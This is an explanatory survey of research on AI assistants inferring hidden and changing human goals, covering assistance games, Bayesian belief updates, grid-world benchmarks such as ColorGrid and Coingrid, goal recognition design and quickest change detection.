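# Testing whether AI assistants can infer hidden, changing human goals in shared environments

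## Helping someone whose goal you cannot see

Goal inference means inferring a person's goal from their actions. An AI assistant working beside someone has to do this whenever the person doesn't state the goal, perhaps because they are busy or find it hard to put into words. It gets harder when the goal changes partway through the job. To test how well assistants do this, researchers build small simulated worlds in which one agent, the "human", knows the goal and another, the assistant, has to help without knowing it. The "human" may be a real person or a program that plays one.

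Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, paired a robot with a cook who set out to make a berry smoothie. Once the berries were out and the blender was on, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass. The cook then switched to making a fruit parfait without saying so, and put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The robot inferred the change from that action and went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit. An older method, run on the same opening actions, identified the smoothie but did not recognise the parfait until the last step. This was little more than a demonstration, because the cook was one of the researchers, switched goals at a set moment, and spoke each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it by sight.

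The scene involves three tasks that are easy to confuse: inferring the goal, noticing that it has changed, and using the inference to help. An assistant can manage one and fail at another. A robot that doesn't know whether the cook is making a smoothie or a parfait can still look helpful by fetching yogurt, because both recipes use it. A robot can also notice a change without knowing the new goal. The robot in the kitchen suspects a switch when none of the action sequences it is tracking fits any recipe it knows, and only then does it start to work out which earlier actions still count and which goal they now suggest. Even a correct guess helps little if the robot then reaches for the item the cook was about to pick up. Ghose and colleagues therefore score guessing and helping separately, by counting the steps until the first correct guess after a switch and the extra steps the pair needs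 to finish the dish. They note that most earlier work on inferring human goals assumes that the goal doesn't change.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Many of these tests borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. An *agent* is anything that observes and acts. The *state* is the situation at a given moment (what is in the blender, whether the stove is on), an *action* is one move the agent can make, and the *reward* is a number given after each move. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a cooking task in which nearly every action subtracted one point, so finishing the dish in the fewest moves earned the best total. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. A *policy* is the agent's rule for how likely it is to take each available action, given what it has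 observed so far. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. Their rewards may conflict, as in chess, or coincide, as when two cooks want the same dinner. As each agent learns, it changes the environment for the others, so a habit that once worked with a partner may fail after the partner's behavior changes.

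Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of the most common learning algorithms. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, works out which actions led to more reward than expected, and shifts the policy towards them, with a limit on how far any one batch can move it. It then repeats this with a fresh batch. Nothing in the procedure refers to goals or to other people's intentions. If an assistant trained this way learns to infer what its partner wants, it does so because inferring led to more reward. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent its own copy of the procedure and its own experience to learn from, so each agent treats its partner as a changing part of the environment.

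A *benchmark environment* is a world of this kind with known rules and an agreed score, which its makers release so that other groups can test their algorithms and compare results. One example is *ColorGrid* (2025), a grid of coloured blocks in which only one colour earns points. That colour changes at random, and the assistant isn't told which it is.

### The assistance game

The usual formal model is the *assistance game*. Two players, the human and the assistant, share one reward function, but only the human knows its parameters. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use in *AssistanceZero*, a study of an assistant that helps people build houses in a Minecraft-like world, the ingredients are these:

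- a set of states $S$;
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant (R for "robot");
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goal parameters, where a particular $\theta$ can be anything that encodes the goal, such as a recipe, a blueprint, or the tests a piece of software should pass;
- a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ from which chance draws the opening state and the goal;
- a transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$, which gives the odds of each next state after both have acted;
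- a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

At the start, the goal $\theta$ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players act, both receive the same reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The human's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on the goal, but the assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ can depend only on the history $h_t$, the record of all states and actions so far. The assistant needs this history because the current state of the kitchen may fit every recipe on the list, while the order in which the cook took things off the shelf may fit only one.

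The quantity to maximise is the joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

$J$ is the discounted sum of the shared reward over an episode, averaged over goals, opening states and everything else left to chance. It has no term for a correct guess about the goal. The assistant's score depends only on what happens to the dish, so a high score can occur without a good inference, and vice versa.

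### From two players to one

Two players are harder to analyse than one, but the problem becomes simpler if the human's policy is held fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit the result to Shah and colleagues (2020), point out that finding the assistant's best reply is then a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the present one and the action taken. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see some of the state and has to reason about it from clues.

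The argument takes a few lines. Bundle the visible state and the goal into one larger state $(s, \theta)$, of which the assistant sees only $s$. When the assistant chooses $a^R$, the human's action comes from $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, and because that policy no longer changes, the human's choice is simply a chance event whose odds depend on the larger state. Averaging over it gives the odds of the next state,

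$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

and the same averaging gives the expected reward. The goal carries over unchanged. What remains is one decision-maker, a partly hidden state, and a stream of clues consisting of the human's actions and their results. The human has become part of the scenery.

What the assistant should carry from step to step is its *belief*, a probability for each possible goal. After every human action, Bayes' rule updates it:

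$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The transition rule drops out of this formula because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The assistant can therefore learn about the goal only through $\pi_H$, its model of how a person with a given goal would act. If that model is wrong, the inference will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

To illustrate the update with invented numbers, suppose the assistant thinks the cook is nine times as likely to be making a smoothie as a parfait. A cook making a smoothie puts yogurt in the glass by mistake 5 percent of the time, and a cook making a parfait puts it there 80 percent of the time. When the assistant sees yogurt go into the glass, it multiplies the odds of a parfait by 0.8/0.05, or 16. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, so the probability it gives to a parfait rises from 10 percent to 64 percent.

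If the assistant were told the goal, nothing about the problem would be hidden. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the remaining problem as an MDP in which a single player chooses both the human's and the assistant's actions. No assistant that has to guess the goal can expect to do better than this player, so the player's score is a natural upper limit for a test.

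### A goal drawn once

The standard definition draws $\theta$ at random once, at the start, and keeps it fixed for the whole episode. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) explicitly states that the goal does not change during the episode. The cook who abandons the smoothie breaks this assumption, and an assistant that relies on it is slow to recognize the new goal. Suppose that, in the same invented kitchen, the cook acts like a smoothie-maker for long enough that the odds reach 999 to 1 in favor of the smoothie. When the cook then puts yogurt in the glass, the assistant's probability for the parfait rises but stays below 2 percent. The assistant needs three surprises of that strength before it considers the parfait more likely, because it still gives full weight to evidence about a goal the cook has given up.

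The mathematics allows the goal to change. In *NOPA* (2023), a study of home assistants, the formal model includes a transition rule that gives the probability of each next goal, given the current goal, the state of the world and the helper's action. The assistant's problem is still a POMDP. When updating its beliefs, the assistant now also shifts some probability from each goal to the others before it uses the next clue, so it never fully rules out a goal the human might switch to. *ColorGrid* belongs to this wider class of problems, in which the goal can change.

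### Where the framework came from

The model derives from two earlier ones that make different assumptions about the human. One is the hidden-goal Markov decision process of Fern and his co-workers at Oregon State University, in which the human's policy is part of the problem's description, alongside the states and the rewards. The policy need not be optimal, but Fern and colleagues assume that the human is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. Their examples were everyday tasks, such as cooking a dish or finding a folder on a computer desktop. They noted that a practical system would need to handle users who change their intentions, but left this for future work.

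This research also builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes an expert and infers the reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, assuming the expert acts efficiently and alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a player who shares a reward with the learner. The human therefore has a reason to teach, even if that means doing the immediate task somewhat less well.

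In their office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A human thinking only of their own turn makes two staples, for 1.02 points, since one of each would bring 1.00. But a robot that starts out treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely, and assumes the human is acting alone, learns only that staples are worth more. It makes 90 of them, for 45.9 points. If the human had made one of each, and the robot had taken that to mean the two are worth nearly the same, it would have made 50 of each, for 50 points. Making one of each would then have lost 0.02 points on the human's turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

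When both policies must be chosen, the human can no longer be treated as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this joint problem also reduces to a POMDP, but a much larger one. Its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who, at each step, gives the human an instruction that specifies an action for each possible goal. With eight recipes and ten possible actions, there are a hundred million such instructions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information, though most sizeable problems still can't be solved exactly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study an informed human and an uninformed assistant who interact repeatedly,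 and measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

### What a test would have to show

A test must at least include goals that call for different kinds of help. In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game, an assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, so doing this is weak evidence that it has inferred the goal. Adding the final decorations requires specific knowledge of the house.

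A test also needs something to compare the score with. One of the older experiments, the doorman task of Fern and colleagues, already had this. A person crosses a grid of 49 cells to collect wood, food or gold and has to open a door at every step, while the assistant tries to open the right door in advance. With twelve graduate students as users, the assistants cut the number of actions by 51 and 55 percent, depending on the method. An assistant that picked one of the four doors at random would save 25 percent, and one that knew the goal would save 78 percent, because the user always opens the first door. The better assistant therefore covered a little over half the gap between random guessing and knowing the goal, which is respectable but less impressive than the raw figure suggests.

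The doorman's users kept one goal per trial, so the experiment could not show whether the assistant would notice a switch. Testing this requires changing the goal partway through a trial, without announcement and at a time the assistant cannot predict from the clock, then closely examining its performance in the steps that follow. An average score over the whole trial can hide a slow response, because if switches are rare, an assistant can pursue the old goal for ten steps after each one and lose very few points.

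## Hidden goals and unequal information

The steps after a goal switch test inference only if the assistant has no easier way to learn the new goal. For instance, if an on-screen counter goes up after every correct move, the assistant can find the goal by watching the counter and ignoring the human. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing what information the assistant lacks and how it could get that information.

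### What makes a goal hidden

In the notation of the assistance game, a goal $\theta$ is hidden from the assistant if it meets two conditions. The reward must depend on it, so that in at least one situation $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ changes when $\theta$ changes. And the assistant's observation $o^R$ must not depend on it once the state of the world is fixed:

$$P(o^R \mid s, \theta) = P(o^R \mid s)$$

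Anyone with access to the simulation can check the second condition by freezing the world, changing the goal, and comparing the assistant's input before and after. If any number differs, the goal isn't hidden. Information is *asymmetric* if the human does see $\theta$ and can act on it. The goal then affects the human's actions, which affect the state, and a test of goal inference should let the assistant learn about the goal this way.

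A partly visible world poses a different problem from a hidden goal. A robot that can't see into the next room is missing part of the state $s$, which it can observe by walking through the door. Even a perfect view of every room would not show it which recipe the cook has in mind. Many environments combine the two problems, so a low score may mean that the assistant misread the human or that it didn't see the relevant part of the environment.

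Hidden goals also occur where interests conflict. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) had two agents collect ingredients for secret, overlapping recipes on a grid that held only enough for one of them to finish. Agents that explicitly estimated the opponent's recipe won 75 to 80 percent of games against agents that didn't. An opponent has a reason to disguise its intentions, whereas a human who shares the assistant's reward has a reason to make them obvious, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in the other.

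### A secret that nobody knows

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) introduced *GoalCycle*, a 13-by-13 grid that rewards agents for reaching identical-looking goal tiles in an order hidden from all of them. Agents earn a point for the first goal tile they reach and another for each further tile they reach in the correct order, and they lose 1.5 points for a tile reached out of order. The grid also contains "experts", which start with no more information about the order than novices but are better at discovering it.

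An agent can discover this secret alone, but only by trial and error. Three tiles allow only two cycles, so after the first tile an agent can try either of the others and will know the order whether or not it guessed right. Four tiles allow six cycles, so finding the order takes more testing. Watching an expert helps only once the expert has done some of this testing, because until then its moves don't depend on the order.

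Agents that trained alone all learned to stop after one tile, and so did agents that trained among experts with ordinary PPO. But agents learned from the experts when Ndousse and colleagues gave them an extra training task, such as predicting what they would see next. Most of those trained on prediction outscored the experts. They waited while an expert made the wrong turns and took the penalties, then followed it. This works because each agent keeps its own reward. An assistant that shared the expert's reward would also have lost the 1.5 points, so waiting for someone else to make the mistakes would be a poor way to help.

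### How a goal can reach the assistant

The human's movements are the earliest evidence of their goal and usually the weakest, since a person walking north may want anything that lies to the north. An assistant that can use them before the human has completed an act must have learned something about how people pursue goals. A completed act, such as taking a red block, is much stronger evidence and much easier to use, because the assistant can follow a fixed rule of going after whatever colour the human took last. Where completed acts are frequent, an assistant may score well just by remembering the last one.

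If the assistant sees the reward during the episode, it can work out the goal with little help from the human. It can pick up one block of each colour and stick to the colour that is rewarded, and because the reward is shared, it also learns the value of everything the human picks up. The test then measures learning by trial and error. Designers can prevent this by giving the reward only at the end of the episode. The learning algorithm still needs the reward to adjust the policy, but this doesn't reveal the goal if the adjustments happen between episodes and each episode draws a new goal.

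*ColorGrid* has an optional extra task that uses the true goal colour as a label, but only during training. The assistant's network predicts the goal colour, and training corrects the prediction against the label. Because the trained assistant never receives the label as an input, a good score would still be evidence that it infers the goal from the leader's behaviour, but not that reward alone can teach this. Training on real people in the same way would also require a record of what each person wanted at each moment, which is hard to get.

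Messages can contain anything from a hint to the full goal. If the human can send the goal's name, the test measures whether the assistant understands the name.

A game can also reveal goals by accident. In another of Raileanu and colleagues' games, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to a goal. The two players come from a pool of five, and the designers hid each player's identity from the other. Otherwise some players could have specialised in reaching the goal and others in holding the door, and a player could have worked out its role from its partner's identity without watching what the partner did.

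### The older grid worlds compared

Two of the standard environments have no hidden goals. In *Overcooked*, cooks share ingredients to make and deliver soup, and the challenge is to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. In *Level-Based Foraging*, agents collect items for reward, sometimes with a limited view. The *Multi-Agent Particle* environments give each agent private goals, such as going to a landmark, and let agents broadcast messages for a small penalty.

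*Coingrid* is a later name for Raileanu and colleagues' coin game. Twelve coins in three colours lie on an 8-by-8 grid, each of two agents privately receives a colour, and each gets ten moves. At the end both receive the same reward,

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of coins the pair collected in the first and second agents' colours, and $n_3$ is the number in the colour that belongs to neither. An agent that knows only its own colour can't tell its partner's coins from the harmful ones.

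| Environment | What an agent may lack | Who knows it | How it can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | no goal | everyone | not needed |
| Level-Based Foraging | parts of the world, in some versions | depends on each agent's view | looking around |
| GoalCycle | the order of the tiles | nobody at first | own trial and error, others' movements, a colour signal |
| Coingrid | the partner's colour | the partner | the partner's movements and pick-ups |
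| Multi-Agent Particle | the partner's goals | the partner | movements, messages |

GoalCycle deliberately uses colour to reveal how well each agent is doing. Agents turn from red towards blue as they collect rewards and go back to red after a penalty, so an observer can see that an expert has just made a mistake without working out what it was trying to do.

Inference is easy to detect in the coin game because an agent that has identified its partner's colour should collect more of those coins than of the third colour. Three types of agent without an explicit estimate of the partner's goal collected equal numbers of both. Two of these types had learned to predict the partner's next action correctly about half the time, but this didn't help them. Raileanu and colleagues' own method did better. It runs the agent's policy from the partner's position and searches for the goal that would best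 explain the partner's moves. It settled on the right colour in about 75 percent of games, usually within the first five steps. An agent that was told the partner's colour did better still, collecting as many of the partner's coins as of its own.

*ColorGrid* is inconsistent about Coingrid. Its text says Coingrid has hidden goals, but its comparison table has a "No" in that column. The text is right by the definition above, because the partner's colour changes the reward and is missing from the agent's observations. Information in Coingrid is asymmetric in both directions, since each agent has half of what the pair needs, whereas in *ColorGrid* only the leader has private information. In the same column, the table has a "No" for Multi-Agent Particle, despite its private goals, and a "Yes" for GoalCycle. These three entries would make sense if the column meant "hidden from every agent", but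 then *ColorGrid* would need a "No" too, because its leader knows the colour. The table also lists GoalCycle's observability as "Full", which is doubtful because Ndousse and colleagues describe agents that see only part of the grid. The table is therefore an unreliable guide to which environments test goal inference.

### An assistant that has to watch

The experiments in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) came closer to the assistance game than any of these grids. A "principal" and an assistant shared a 5-by-5 grid with ten objects of two kinds and had ten steps to collect the objects of one kind. They gained a point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong one, but only the principal saw which kind counted. Both were neural networks that trained together without a message channel, and neither received rewards or updates until a task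 was over. Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs for each experiment and tested them on 100 tasks, which were new to the pairs in most of the experiments.

With a full view of the grid, a principal alone scored 4.0 points. The pair scored 4.6 with the assistant and 4.9 with an assistant that could see the target, so inferring the target gave about two thirds of the gain from seeing it. The effect was larger when the principal lost 0.4 points per move. The principal then scored 1.2 alone, 3.6 with the assistant, and 4.0 with an informed one. With an assistant that had no memory, pairs scored only 4.1 without the movement penalty and 2.0 with it. Without the penalty, this assistant wandered around and never collected anything.

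The next experiment limited each agent's view to the cells immediately around it and moved all the objects to the edge of the grid. Both agents started in the middle. An assistant that set off alone would lose sight of the principal, its only source of evidence about the goal. The trained assistants walked alongside the principal until it did something that revealed the goal, and then went off to collect objects. The pairs scored 4.7 points, of which the assistants contributed 1.9. The limited view helps the experimenter because the assistant's path shows whether it is seeking information about the goal.

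In a third, very small world with one object, the assistant only sometimes knew the target. When it didn't, it moved to where the principal could see it, and the principal stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues describe this exchange as asking and answering a question. However, the agents had trained on all eight possible tasks.

These exchanges show a weakness of training the principal and assistant together. The two networks can turn almost any movement into a private signal, even without a message channel. When moving was heavily penalized, assistants learned to infer information about the target from the principal standing still. In the limited-view experiment, pairs tended to open every game with the same move, and its direction differed between training runs.

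A human partner won't know the code. Ten people who knew nothing about the research each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without, collecting either lemons or plums, with the target fixed throughout each game. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with an assistant, while the principals the assistants had trained with averaged 4.6. In 12 percent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games raised the average to 4.7, which suggests that the assistants had trouble inferring which fruit people wanted but coordinated with them well enough, although leaving out the worst games biases the comparison somewhat in the assistants' favor.

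### Whether behaviour gives the goal away in time

Sometimes an assistant guesses wrong because the map doesn't make the person's goal identifiable. A goal is *identifiable* if people pursuing it behave differently from people pursuing any other goal, and do so early enough for the assistant to use the difference.

Research on *goal recognition design* has a measure for this. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it is the start of a shortest path to one goal and also the start of a shortest path to another. The *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment $D$, or *wcd*, is the length of the longest such sequence:

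$$wcd(D) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} |\pi|,$$

where $\Pi_D$ is the set of non-distinctive sequences and $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in one of them. A low value is good for the observer.

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, where a passenger can walk four steps before having to turn towards either gate. One grid with this property has the entrance at the bottom and the gates four rows up, one two columns to the left and the other two columns to the right. Each gate is six steps away, and 15 shortest paths lead to it. A passenger who walks straight up first reveals nothing for four steps and turns on the fifth, which leaves an assistant one step to help. If that isn't enough time to open the gate, the assistant has to guess which gate the passenger wants and start opening it before the turn. But if passengers choose among the 15 paths at random, they take only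 about 1.3 steps on average before their first sideways step, so the worst case can be much worse than the typical one.

A single barrier directly above the entrance fixes the problem. The passenger must now turn left or right immediately, the *wcd* falls from 4 to 0, and both gates are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues look for changes like this, which reveal the goal sooner without lengthening anyone's shortest path.

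The *wcd* shows how long even a perfect observer might have to wait to identify the human's goal. It matters more when the goal can switch. If a goal lasts three steps and the shared stretch is four, the human may drop the goal before doing anything that reveals it, and no algorithm could do better than guess. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats both "goal transparency" and its opposite, "goal privacy", as properties to optimise, so designers could deliberately include both easy and hard maps in a benchmark.

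The original measure assumes that people always take a shortest path and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) relaxes the first assumption. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* relaxes the second by counting the steps until the *observed* part of a path reveals the goal, which is the relevant number for an assistant that can see only the neighbouring cells. Real people's goals are even harder to infer, because someone heading for the left gate may drift right for no reason. No single step then rules a goal out, so a designer has to decide how probable a goal must be before it counts as revealed. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with models trained on human behaviour and tests the redesigned environments on human subjects.

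### Should the human be allowed to speak?

The passenger could also just say which gate. *ColorGrid* rules this out by not letting the agents send messages. The paper argues that people often can't stop to explain, and gives the example of elder care, where a task may be too urgent for anyone to describe a new goal in detail.

Another line of work treats speech as evidence of the same kind as action. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, used a maze game called *Doors, Keys & Gems*, in which a human wants one of four gems and a robot can fetch keys and unlock doors. They prepared 20 animated episodes in six mazes and wrote an instruction for each, such as "Pass me the blue key." Of 120 participants, half saw the animations with the instruction and half without, and at four or five points in each episode they marked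 the gems they thought likely. A Bayesian model made the same judgments, using the language model GPT-3 to estimate how probable an instruction was under each plan. The average probability given to the correct gem was as follows:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
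| Model, without | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction roughly doubled people's confidence in the right gem before anyone had moved, but by the end it made almost no difference. The instruction alone didn't identify the gem because it usually mentioned only a key or a door. In one maze, the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The human could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer a different door, so the request suggests the goal is the yellow or blue gem, and only later movements show which. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without.

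An assistant could probably infer less than these numbers suggest, because the participants and the model were outside observers who also saw the robot's moves, which followed a plan made with the goal in mind. A real assistant can't learn the goal from its own moves. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) shows that if an assistant treats its own moves as evidence and has stood still so far, it may conclude that the human wants something that requires no help. The paper's assistant therefore updates its belief using only what the human does and says. In the gem mazes and a simulated household, it was more accurate and more helpful than both a version that used actions alone and one that took instructions literally.

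The elder-care argument works against tests in which the human has to explain everything, but it is weaker against tests that allow short, ambiguous requests, which people make even when busy. Silence is still better for measuring how well an assistant interprets behaviour. Ying and colleagues showed the same episodes with and without words to measure how much words and behaviour each contribute. Neither instruction study changed the goal partway through an episode. If the goal did change, an instruction given at the start would be evidence for a goal the human no longer has.

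## Goals that change during the task

When a person's goal changes, some of the earlier evidence about it goes out of date. But people also do unexpected things while their goal stays the same, so an assistant that treats every surprise as a sign of a new goal will keep discarding evidence that is still valid. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by using a record of past experience, without further training. According to the survey, such an agent has to work out which parts of its record still describe its current environment.

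### What an unexpected action can mean

When the cook who has been making a smoothie puts yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, the cook's goal, $\theta$, may have changed. If so, the switched-on blender is no longer evidence about what the cook wants, although the berries on the counter may still be.

The glass could also be the next step of the old goal, if this smoothie recipe starts with a layer of yogurt. Whether that counts as a switch depends on how the designer defines a goal. For Ghose and colleagues, a goal is a whole recipe, so finishing a step doesn't change it. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use smaller goals such as "open the oven", so the goal changes whenever the user finishes a step. Their system helps people steer a robot arm, and a language model keeps proposing new candidate goals. Once the oven is open, the list might include putting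 food in it. An assistant could predict many of these changes from the usual order of the steps, so predicting them is weak evidence that it would notice when a user changes their mind. Knowing the steps is still useful. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* presents a Bayesian model that predicted how people divide a sequence of actions into subgoals, and simulations in which learning the subgoals improved an artificial assistant's performance.

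Or the world may have changed. If the blender has broken, the cook may still want a smoothie and be looking for another way to make it. The transition rule $p$ has changed, but $\theta$ has not. A change in the world can also cause a new goal, as when hospital staff have to deal with an emergency. Ong, Quieta and Basura built a model for this kind of setting in *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, and report that it inferred the intentions of people steering a simulated nurse very well. Visible emergencies complicate a test of goal inference, though, because if an alarm precedes every change of goal, an assistant can learn to respond to the alarm and ignore the person.

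A cook who is still learning to work with the robot may also act differently while wanting the same thing. For example, if the robot has filled the blender every time so far, the cook may start leaving that job to it, which changes the human's policy $\pi_H$. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) studies this kind of change in a game where a robot tries to pick the same block as a person. Some people ignore the robot, some copy its last choice and some avoid it, and the same person can switch from copying to avoiding.

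Finally, the cook may have put the yogurt in the wrong place by mistake, in which case nothing has changed at all.

The assistant usually can't tell from one action whether the cook has made a mistake, changed goals, found the blender broken or followed a learned habit, but it often can from what happens next. After a mistake, the cook goes back to actions that fit the smoothie, whereas after a change of goal, the later actions fit another recipe. A broken blender may be visible, and a habit learned from working with the robot will probably carry over to the next dish. In a simulation, experimenters can produce each kind of event separately and check that the assistant doesn't respond to all of them in the same way.

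### Predict and update

The standard model of a goal that switches is a *hidden Markov model*. It has a hidden state that changes from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on its present value, and each step produces a clue about that state. In this case the hidden state is the goal and the clue is the human's action. The assistant revises its belief in two stages. It first predicts how the goal may have changed since the last step:

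$$\bar{b}_{t+1}(\theta') = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta' \mid \theta)\, b_t(\theta)$$

Then it updates the prediction with the action it has just seen:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta') \propto \pi_H(a^H_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, \theta')\, \bar{b}_{t+1}(\theta')$$

The second stage is the same Bayesian update used for a fixed goal. A model of how people plan can provide the probability of each action under each possible goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this approach, called inverse planning, to model how people infer one another's goals.

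For a worked example with invented numbers, take a grid with red, blue and green blocks, where one colour is the goal. At each step, the goal changes with probability 1/48, and the other two colours are equally likely to replace it. If the assistant's belief in red is $b$, one prediction gives

$$\frac{47}{48}\,b + \frac{1}{96}(1-b) = \frac{1}{96} + \frac{31}{32}\,b.$$

Red keeps 47/48 of its own probability and gains 1/96 of what the other colours have. Each prediction therefore moves the belief 1/32 of the way towards 1/3, the value that represents complete ignorance. If the goal was certainly red $n$ steps ago and the assistant has had no evidence since, its belief in red is

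$$b_n(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^n.$$

After 32 steps this is about 0.575, which leaves about 0.213 each for blue and green. The human, who has been out of sight, now reappears and takes a step towards a blue block. Suppose that this step has a likelihood of 0.7 if the goal is blue and 0.2 if it is red or green. The assistant multiplies each belief by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

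| Goal | Before the step | Likelihood | Product | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.575 | 0.2 | 0.115 | 0.375 |
| Blue | 0.213 | 0.7 | 0.149 | 0.486 |
| Green | 0.213 | 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.139 |

Blue is now the most likely goal, though its probability is still slightly below 0.5. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. A second step towards blue would raise its probability to 0.764. An assistant that assumed a fixed goal would still be certain of red, because it would give blue a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

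The single step had such a large effect because the assistant had gone so long without evidence. If the assistant had just watched a long run of steps towards red, with the same likelihoods, its belief in red would have been about 0.99, and one step towards blue would have raised its belief in blue only to about 0.05.

### Fast detection and false alarms

Allowing for switches limits how confident the assistant can be before it sees the next action. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive this limit for two alternatives. If the probability of a switch is $H$ per step, the odds in favour of one alternative going into the next observation can't be higher than $(1-H)/H$ to 1, however much evidence has built up for it. With $H$ = 1/48, the limit is 47 to 1. The assistant whose odds had reached 999 to 1 in favour of the smoothie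 needed three surprises to change its mind, but with odds capped at 47 to 1, it would need two.

An assistant that assumes a higher switch rate notices a change of goal even sooner, but the human's mistakes mislead it more easily. In the example with three colours, suppose the human has been walking towards red for some time, then changes goal and takes only steps towards blue. An assistant that assumes a switch rate of 1/48 starts to favour blue on the fourth step, while one that assumes a rate of 1/4 does so on the second. But a human who still wants red also steps towards blue 20 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the next two both go towards blue is 4 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for the next four. The assistant that assumes the higher rate will therefore abandon a correct guess much more often.

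Statisticians study the same problem as *quickest change detection*, which means detecting as soon as possible that a stream of data has begun to come from a different source. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video (2019)*, which applies the theory to recognising objects in video, gives two standard measures. The average detection delay is the average time from a change to the alarm, taken for the worst possible moment of change. The false alarm rate is one divided by the average time until an alarm when nothing ever changes. Without a limit on false alarms, a detector could minimise delay by raising the alarm at the first frame.

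*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection (2021)*, a survey, illustrates the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms with a stream of noisy numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500. The change is hard to see because the standard deviation is 1. One approach detects it 60 samples late, and an attempt to detect it sooner produces a false alarm at sample 112, long before the change. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability (2025)* gives a bound in which the minimum delay grows roughly with the logarithm of one over the permitted false-alarm probability. Each tenfold cut in that probability therefore adds about the same number of steps, and that number is smaller when the actions are more distinctive.

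An assistant that changes its guess at every step will often hit on the new goal soon after a switch, but only by luck. A benchmark should therefore measure how often the assistant abandons the right goal as well as how long it takes to notice a new one.

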